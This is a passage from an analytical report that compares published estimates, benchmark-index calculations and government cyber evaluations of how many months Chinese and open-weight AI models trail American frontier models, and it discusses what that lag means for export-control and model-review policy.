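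### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek wrote in the technical report on its V4 model that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months. CAISI tested V4 Pro and put it roughly eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Neither is neutral, because DeepSeek wants customers and CAISI is part of the American government. But a company has little reason to exaggerate how far behind it is, so DeepSeek's figure of three months is a useful rough lower limit for its own model. That is a month longer than the top of the 30 to 60 day range, though it doesn't rule out a shorter lag for Kimi K3, which another company released later.

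In January 2026 Justin Lin of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years below 20%. His forecast is weak evidence of how far behind Chinese companies are now, although people sometimes quote it as evidence of a large gap. A Chinese company could stay two months behind for five years without ever overtaking the American ones. The forecast is more relevant to the fear that a short delay would hand over the lead permanently, since Lin doubted that Chinese companies would get ahead even over several years.

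Tang Jie, the co-founder and chief AI scientist of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), warned that the gap "may in fact be widening". According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, his reason was that American companies have many unreleased models, while Chinese developers have published most of their best ones. Tests of public models would therefore make China look closer than it is. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June that it was "quite possible" that China privately had very good models (*Axios' China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). Tang has the stronger case, because he helps run a leading Chinese laboratory and Stamos offered only a possibility. ChinaTalk also reports evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best ones for months. It adds two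 months to Epoch's seven for this reason, though that addition is the writer's personal estimate.

Zhang Chi, a former engineer at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also thinks the gap may be growing. He now teaches at Peking University, so he no longer has ByteDance's models to promote. He argued on a podcast that Chinese models with strong test scores are often less effective in real use, according to Index.vn's *Former ByteDance engineer says China's AI industry remains far behind the US*. If he is right, estimates based on test scores understate the lag, even between released models.

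Chinese developers can also benefit from sounding modest. Saying that a shortage of computing power is holding the country back supports a case for state aid, or for permission to buy foreign chips, which Beijing has reportedly discouraged. It might also help persuade Washington that tighter controls are unnecessary. Still, these remarks can't have helped sell Chinese models, and some private expectations are just as pessimistic. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The time between one company's releases can't be compared directly with its lag behind American models, but that lag would probably grow if Moonshot slowed down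 and American developers kept their pace.

### The figures side by side

The most recent numbers come from November and December. On November 27, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier could grow to nine months because of new chip rules and American companies' defences against distillation. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long supported open software, had estimated in September that the lag was three to six months. The table gives only Mozilla's estimate because the nine-month figure is a projection.

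| Date | Who gave the figure | Stated lag | Basis given | Does it mean released models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Nobody identified | 30 to 60 days | None known | Unknown |
| February 2024 | Jenny Xiao | 2 to 3 years | Quality of Chinese models built from scratch | Not stated |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 months | Its own analysis | Not stated |
| June 2025 | David Sacks | 3 to 6 months | None | Not stated |
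| November 2025 | Jensen Huang | "Nanoseconds" | None for the figure | Not stated |
| Early 2026 | Demis Hassabis | "A matter of months" | General impression | Not stated |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | Its own test results | Yes |
| April 2026 | Mahmood | About 7 months | Prevailing view | Not stated |
| April 2026 | Chan | "Several months or more" | Industry benchmarks | Yes, in effect |
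| June 2026 | David Sacks | 6 to 9 months | None | Not stated |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | 3 to 6 months | Its own estimate | Yes, open-weight only |
| December 2026 | ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's average plus 2 months | No, adjusted for unreleased models |

Apart from Huang's joke, every numerical estimate with a known author is at least three months, so the 30 to 60 day figure is an outlier even among estimates from people who want to stress how close China is.

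The table is less useful for identifying a trend. "Three to six months" appears in May 2025, June 2025, spring 2026 and September 2026, which could mean that the lag hardly changed or that people were repeating a familiar phrase. The estimates also cover different things, since Mozilla's is for open-weight models and DeepSeek's is for one company. Predictions that the gap would grow and predictions that it would shrink have both done badly. The insiders of 2024 thought China might be falling further behind, and much shorter estimates followed. Four months after Padmanabhuni said the gap would soon vanish, Tom's Hardware was discussing how much it might grow.

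### Why one lag supports opposite policies

The United States can try to lengthen its lead by speeding up its own developers or by slowing down Chinese ones. Sacks favors speeding up American developers and opposes new rules at home, while supporters of export controls want to slow China down. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that the United States could stay ahead, and even extend its lead, if it kept American AI chips out of Chinese hands, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Mast and Banks have each introduced a bill on chip exports. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, made a similar case for controls to the Senate Banking Committee.

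Anthropic also makes this argument in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*. It says that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence but that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, and concludes that the United States should protect that lead with export controls. Export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has an interest in them as well as a strategic argument.

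A short lag can also support looser chip controls. When Sacks gave his first figure in June 2025, he also played down chip smuggling, saying that server racks eight feet tall and weighing two tons "don't walk out doors". A month earlier, the administration had scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited who outside the United States could buy advanced American chips. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* points out that Huang had disliked the rule too. The argument for looser controls is that China is so close that the controls have failed, and American companies should at least earn the revenue from chip sales. Supporters of controls can answer that China would be even closer without them. Chan's testimony supports their case by naming export controls as one reason Chinese laboratories are short of computing power.

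Settling this dispute requires knowing why the lag is short, not just how many months it is. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by using American chips and distilling American models, controls on both would protect the American lead more than lighter regulation would. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, agrees with Sacks that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. He has a good point about the past, since the United States had no mandatory federal review of new models while the gap was closing. But Sacks is mostly warning about rules that don't exist yet, so the past can't show that they would be harmless.

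Politicians of both parties explain why the US might lose the AI race by naming causes that suit them. *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Representative Andy Barr, a Republican from coal-producing Kentucky, said the country was about to lose because China was building coal-fired power plants. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about the company's advanced chips being smuggled into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of putting national security at risk for profit, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

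Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator, complained in November that the country had gone without safeguards to stay ahead of China while selling China the chips to get ahead, KSL's *As US pushes to 'win' AI race* reports. A government could instead combine stricter review at home with tighter controls on chips. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the people in Washington who wanted to get further ahead before slowing down had roughly this in mind, and proposed stricter export controls and measures against distillation. If Chinese models' lag grew from six months to the nine that Tom's Hardware projects, the extra three months would be longer than the 60-day maximum for a review under the Gottheimer bill.

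## Estimates from combined benchmark scores

The average lag of seven months is the easiest to check of the figures officials quote, because Epoch AI publishes its calculation. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model, then measures how long Chinese models take to reach scores that American models already have. Others have made similar calculations with the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models.

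The averages from Epoch's calculations range from three to seven months. Much of the spread comes from small choices, such as how close two scores must be to count as equal.

### One score from many tests

A single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a while. At first almost all of them fail it, and a few years later the best ones get nearly everything right. A simple average of several benchmarks can mislead, because testers rarely run every model on the same ones. A weak model that took only easy tests could average higher than a strong model that took only hard ones.

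The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to solve both problems. Epoch AI draws on 41 benchmarks and links them through models that have taken more than one. Suppose model A scores 80% on an old mathematics test and 30% on a new one. Model B takes only the old test and scores 60%, while model C takes only the new one and scores 50%. C beat A on the new test, and A beat B on the old one, so C is probably the best of the three, even though its score is lower than B's.

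Epoch estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, looking for the values that best fit all the results. Epoch AI assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope, a, is how sharply scores rise around that point. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 50% and one at 150 should score 73%, a gain of 23 percentage points. The curve flattens near the top, so going from 165 to 170 should raise the score by only about one percentage point, from 98.2% to 99.3%.

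Epoch fixed the ECI's arbitrary scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. Google DeepMind, whose models the index scores, funded the technical paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers worked on the paper. But Epoch owns the index and runs it independently.

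Critics question whether equal steps on such a scale represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistician's assumptions. This is a good objection to claims like "China is eight points behind". It matters much less for a lag in months, which depends mainly on which model scored higher and when each came out. Stretching the top half of the scale would change the point gap between two models, but not their order or release dates.

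### From scores to a lag

Epoch AI calculates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones on each day, and its headline figure is the average of those daily lags. For each day, it takes the highest-scoring Chinese model released so far and counts the time since the leading American model last scored the same or lower. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

The daily lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. A lag measured on the day of a Chinese launch will therefore usually be shorter than the average for the surrounding months.

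Epoch AI's comparison covers models released from 2023 to December 2025. Every model that led the index in that time was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The average is a poor guide to the lag in 2026 because it includes GPT-4, which was an unusual case. GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's ranking of the longest leads.

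At the end of 2025, however, no Chinese model had yet surpassed the score of OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

Epoch recalculates all its scores when it adds new results, so even this finding is less firm than it looks. In the scores behind the US–China comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.16 points behind o3 (144.60 to 146.76). By late May 2026 the gap was 0.81 points (146.46 to 147.27), although neither model had changed. Under the one-point rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 had gone from being behind o3 to being equal to it.

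In a newer estimate from late 2026, 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. That lag is close to Epoch's long-run average, which suggests that it did not shrink much over the year.

### Kimi K2.6, worked through

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on April 20, 2026. Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.60, slightly above the 150.00 of GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025. American developers passed Kimi K2.6's level with their next big step, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on November 18, 2025 and has a score of 153.45. The lag on the day Kimi K2.6 launched was therefore 153 days, or about five months.

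The one-point rule makes no difference here, because Gemini 3 Pro is 1.85 points ahead. But other reasonable ways of counting give very different results for the same model.

| What the count measures | Counting starts | Days to April 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to beat GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 256 |
| Time since an American model passed Kimi K2.6's score | November 18, 2025 | 153 |
| The same, if Kimi K2.6 counts as level with every American model of 2025 | February 5, 2026 | 74 |

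The first two counts differ by more than three months because American progress came in jumps. Nobody released a model with a score between 151.60 and 153.45 in September or October, though American companies may have had one in-house.

The last row is hypothetical, but Epoch could reach a similar result with the more generous rule it uses for open-weight models. The best American score at the end of 2025 was 154.19, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scored 2.6 points lower, and both scores are uncertain by several points. Under that rule, if the difference is not statistically significant, the lag is counted only from February 5, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out.

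The pace of American progress provides a rough check on the lag in the table. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On April 20 the best American model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.73, making the score gap 6.13 points. At 14 points a year, that is 160 days of progress, close to the 153 days in the table. On April 23 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The score gap grew by about a quarter, to 7.75 points, while the lag grew by three days.

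### The lag of open-weight models

Many of the figures in the debate compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI published the first of these in October 2025, covering January 2023 to October 2025. Its headline figure was a lag of three months. The more exact estimate was 3.5 months, and Epoch was 90% confident that the true value was between 1.1 and 5.3 months. The low end of that range, 33 days, is one of the few published numbers within the claimed 30 to 60 days.

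The newer estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. It found an average lag of four months under the generous rule. Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark results, recalculated all the scores for each sample, and counted an open-weight model as level with an American leader if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. A model that lost in 94 of 100 recalculations would still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months.

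The average score gap over those five months was eight points. At 14 points a year, that is nearly seven months of progress, so the stricter figure of six months probably better describes how far behind the open-weight models were. The four-month figure is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data. By Epoch's rule of thumb for task length, an eight-point lead means the American models could complete tasks about three times as long.

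The open-weight lag has been a good stand-in for the Chinese lag in 2026, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai made the highest-scoring open-weight models and the leading American models were all closed. It was a much worse one in 2024. That summer, Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the open-weight lag disappeared for several weeks. The best Chinese model was several points lower. Partly because of Llama, Epoch's average open-weight lag for 2023 to 2025 was three months, while its average Chinese lag for almost the same period was seven. Epoch also calculated the two averages differently. The Chinese average gave equal weight to every day, so the long wait to match GPT-4 counted heavily, while the open-weight average gave equal weight to every step on the score scale.

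Using open-weight models as a stand-in for Chinese models can also make China look further behind than it is, because some Chinese models are closed. At the end of March 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.08 on the ECI, ahead of the open-weight Kimi K2.5 at 148.22. The difference was small, but it could grow if Chinese companies stop publishing their best models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was proprietary when it came out in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*, and became open-weight later. The weeks in between would count towards the open-weight lag, even though customers could already use the model.

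In the most recent open-weight figures, from December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The leading open-weight model is still Chinese, so its 93-day lag is also a fair estimate for China. If Amazon or another American company took the lead, the open-weight lag would no longer measure China's position.

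### The figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's Cyber ECI, scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The Cyber ECI is separate from Epoch's general index and includes many cybersecurity tests that the general index leaves out. In late November Tom's Hardware cited the report as finding a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the figure is for cyber skills and isn't evidence that GLM-5.3 was equally far behind in mathematics or writing.

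The cyber lag may be more useful for the debate about reviews, though, because cyber threats are a main concern of both the June order and the Gottheimer bill. The British government's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On either estimate, a 60-day review would finish before an open-weight model with similar cyber skills was likely to appear.

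### Lags from the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis also reduces a model's results to one number. Its Intelligence Index combines nine or ten tests, depending on the version, including coding, scientific questions and professional tasks. The company runs the same set on the models it ranks, so it doesn't have to link different tests as Epoch does. But with so few tests, the index depends heavily on which ones it includes.

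The calculation that found the shortest lag uses this index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) examines the 23 of 324 open-weight models that scored higher than every earlier open-weight model. For each, the lag is the time since the first closed model reached the same score. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Recent lags were mostly between 2 and 3.5 months, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

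A lag of 2.2 months is about 67 days, slightly longer than the 30 to 60 day range. If a 60-day review had delayed Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek had kept to its schedule, the American model would have been out for only a week before an equal Chinese model was released. This is the best support for the claim in the combined scores.

The 2.2-month (67-day) lag is weak support, because it depends on Sonnet 4.6 being the first American model at its level. On Epoch's ECI, Sonnet 4.6 scores 152.58, and Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, 2025, three months before Sonnet 4.6 came out. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is as good as Sonnet 4.6, the ECI would put its lag at more than five months. The two American models are less than a point apart, well within the margin of error, so neither index is clearly right about which was better. The estimated lag therefore depends on which of two nearly tied models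 is counted as the first to reach that level. CAISI's estimate of eight months for the same DeepSeek model is closer to the longer figure.

The selection of models also shortens these lags. Yaroslavvb measures the lag only on days when a newly launched open-weight model sets a record, which is when the lag is at its lowest. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 103 days after GPT-5.4, the model it matched. If no better open-weight model had appeared for another month, a daily count like Epoch's would have reached 133 days.

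| Source | Who is behind | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average; 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 under the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | Record-setting open-weight models, on launch day | To June 2026 | 2.2 to 9.8 months; latest 3.4 |
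| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber skills only | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

None of the averages in the table is below three months. Even if every day of review took a day off the lead, a 60-day wait would leave at least one month at the low end and five at the high end. Epoch thinks its open-weight figures may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. But missing results also bias the figures upward, because a new open-weight model doesn't count until it has scores on four benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch noted that several promising models were still missing.

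### Why a small score gap can go with a long lag

The estimates most favorable to China are gaps in benchmark scores. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In May 2023 it was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. The fall is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the 2026 figure is given as a percentage and the 2023 figures in percentage points.

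*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts measured a score gap of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, gave a gap of around 3%, which it also called a record low. Stanford's figure from six months earlier was lower than both records, so these can't all be measurements of the same thing.

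A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, the model was 3.9% behind GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same results would have put Kimi K2.6 10.6% behind, but the lag would still have been 153 days.

As both countries' models approach full marks on an ordinary test, the gap between their scores shrinks towards zero even if the lag stays the same. On the invented benchmark above, models with capabilities of 165 and 170 would score within about one percentage point of each other, although gaining five points of capability takes more than four months at the recent American pace.

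On the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes this as a 17% gap and matches GLM-5.2 to a Western model about four months older. By September 1, the best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed model. Mozilla, however, estimated that open-weight models were still about 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The score gap had fallen by two-thirds, while the estimated lag had hardly changed. This comparison is only approximate because Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete, not on index scores.

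In the autumn, by contrast, the gap in points grew sixfold while the estimated lag fell from about four months to about three. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, a gap of 18. Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came about a week later, was 93 days. New American models explain some of the wider gap, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June but has 39 on version 4.3 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Comparing the September and November gaps could therefore give the false impression that China had fallen much further behind.

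## Estimates from fresh and undisclosed tests

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a developer can raise a model's score without improving the model. The training data may include the questions and their answers, because websites copy and discuss them. A developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble the test. Suppose a Chinese model can solve 60 of 100 questions without help but has seen the answers to half of the other 40, so it scores 80. If the first American model to score 80 came out six months after the first to score 60, the Chinese model's lag will look six months too short.

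Companies also choose which results to publish and how to run the tests. A model usually does better with more time to reason, a higher limit on how much text it can read and write, or better software tools. An evaluator can correct for these choices, even with public questions, by running every model under the same conditions. To correct for memorised answers, the evaluator also needs questions that the developer hasn't seen.

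Outsiders can't check whether the questions in an undisclosed test are fair. Sending the questions to a developer's servers also reveals them to the developer. Evaluators can avoid revealing them with an open-weight model by running it on their own machines.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, tested it on nine benchmarks from five domains, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek could not have trained on the questions in PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. In each PortBench task, a model has to rewrite a working command-line tool in another programming language. CAISI also counts the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, as undisclosed, although a few outside parties may have seen some of the puzzles.

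| Domain | Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | Undisclosed | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | Public | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | 79 |
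| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | 96 | 94 | 99 |

GPT-5.5 was 7 points ahead of DeepSeek on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, but 34 points ahead on PortBench. The gap is smaller on SWE-Bench partly because both models score closer to full marks there, which leaves less room for a difference. Comparing odds roughly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times DeepSeek's on SWE-Bench, where GPT-5.5's odds were 81 to 19, and about 4.5 times DeepSeek's on PortBench.

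Memorised answers probably don't explain all of this. GPT-5.5 had a similarly large advantage on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 hacking exercises. DeepSeek left that test out of its technical report, along with PortBench and the semi-private puzzles. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, so someone relying on the company's own tables could have estimated a lag of about 60 days.

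### From test scores to eight months

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. CAISI uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch, but fits it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and uses one slope for all tasks. It scores capability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

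DeepSeek scored 800 points, about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's record-setting models and found that the American line tends to be roughly eight months ahead.

Epoch's method would probably give a shorter lag from the same scores, because it starts counting when an American model surpasses the Chinese model's level, while CAISI starts when an American model first reaches it. On Epoch's index, the next big American improvement after GPT-5 was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so a model that matched GPT-5 would have been about five months behind in late April.

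The eight-month estimate also depends on how CAISI weights its tests. It gives each domain equal weight, but abstract reasoning and cybersecurity have only one test each among the nine. Within those nine, the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst make up half the total weight. If every test counted equally, they would make up a third, and the lag would probably be somewhat shorter. There is a good argument for CAISI's choice, though, because otherwise three very similar mathematics tests would count for more than all of cybersecurity.

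Mathematics was the only domain where DeepSeek nearly matched the best American model, and it scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three tests. The most likely reason is that the tests were too easy to separate the models. OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is one problem. The problems also come from student competitions of 2024 and 2025, and models may have seen them in training. DeepSeek may well be strong at mathematics, since developers can train models on huge numbers of problems with short answers that computers can check. But these tests can't show how well it would do on harder, new problems.

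### Whether CAISI can be trusted

The Decoder warned that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business, and some of CAISI's publicity has been pointedly critical. NIST's press release on CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, was titled *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and described the company's models as behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

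The evaluation of V4 Pro is harder to dismiss. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that a faulty installation lowered the model's scores. It also published a result favorable to DeepSeek: V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but readers have to trust CAISI for the PortBench result.

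The Decoder also objects that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it holding fairly steady. This objection is about the trend, and a steady gap could still be eight months long. CAISI doesn't say in its written findings that the lag is growing, and the gap in scores can widen without the lag getting longer. The two charts could also both be accurate, because the Artificial Analysis index includes different tests.

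CAISI's next big evaluation found a shorter lag, which is some evidence that CAISI isn't simply trying to make China look weak. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, released on June 16, as similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.

The fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six may not reflect real progress by China. CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 this time and so did not test abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had been weak. That left PortBench as the only undisclosed test of capability. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.8, and Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But on PortBench, Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2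 significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

The GLM-5.2 report also shows that small choices in testing can change a model's scores. For the mathematics problems, CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer, and the model scored 5% to 10% lower without it.

### Cyber tests by the British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not share CAISI's interest in American companies, though Britain is a close ally of the United States. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest tasks suit a technically trained person with little security experience, and the hardest need a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

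AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack alone. One range, "The Last Ones", copies a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Chinese model | Test | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
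| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old American model that had not been at the cyber frontier.

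AISI is more confident in the results from the short tasks, because it has many of them and only a few ranges. When a model stalls halfway through a simulated attack, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

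AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from these results. A Chinese model could, for example, be four months behind at hacking and ten months behind at biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives AISI's only general estimate, which is that open models are four to eight months behind, based on other organisations' data.

The lag matters to AISI mainly because it gives network defenders time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers can download something equally good. If a release delay pushed an American launch back 60 days and the Chinese schedule didn't change, defenders who depend on the public version would have two months to prepare instead of four. Giving them early access during the review would avoid most of the problem.

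GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had caught up with American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has seen. AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. One later test suggests they might. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who gave several models 100 tasks from an internal benchmark on taking control of a running program. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of trials and GLM-5.3 in 4%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Z.ai unveiled GLM-5.3 in mid-August, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), about four months after Mythos Preview. That gap fits AISI's range, but the comparison is rough because the success rates are very low, and Anthropic has an interest in warning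 about Chinese models.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 within a week of its launch on July 16, before Moonshot had released the weights. They could run only a few cyber tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a large gap but does not convert it into months.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious result is the ability to run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this on an average of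 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the best American models at 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The range has no active defenders, so the institutes conclude only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access.

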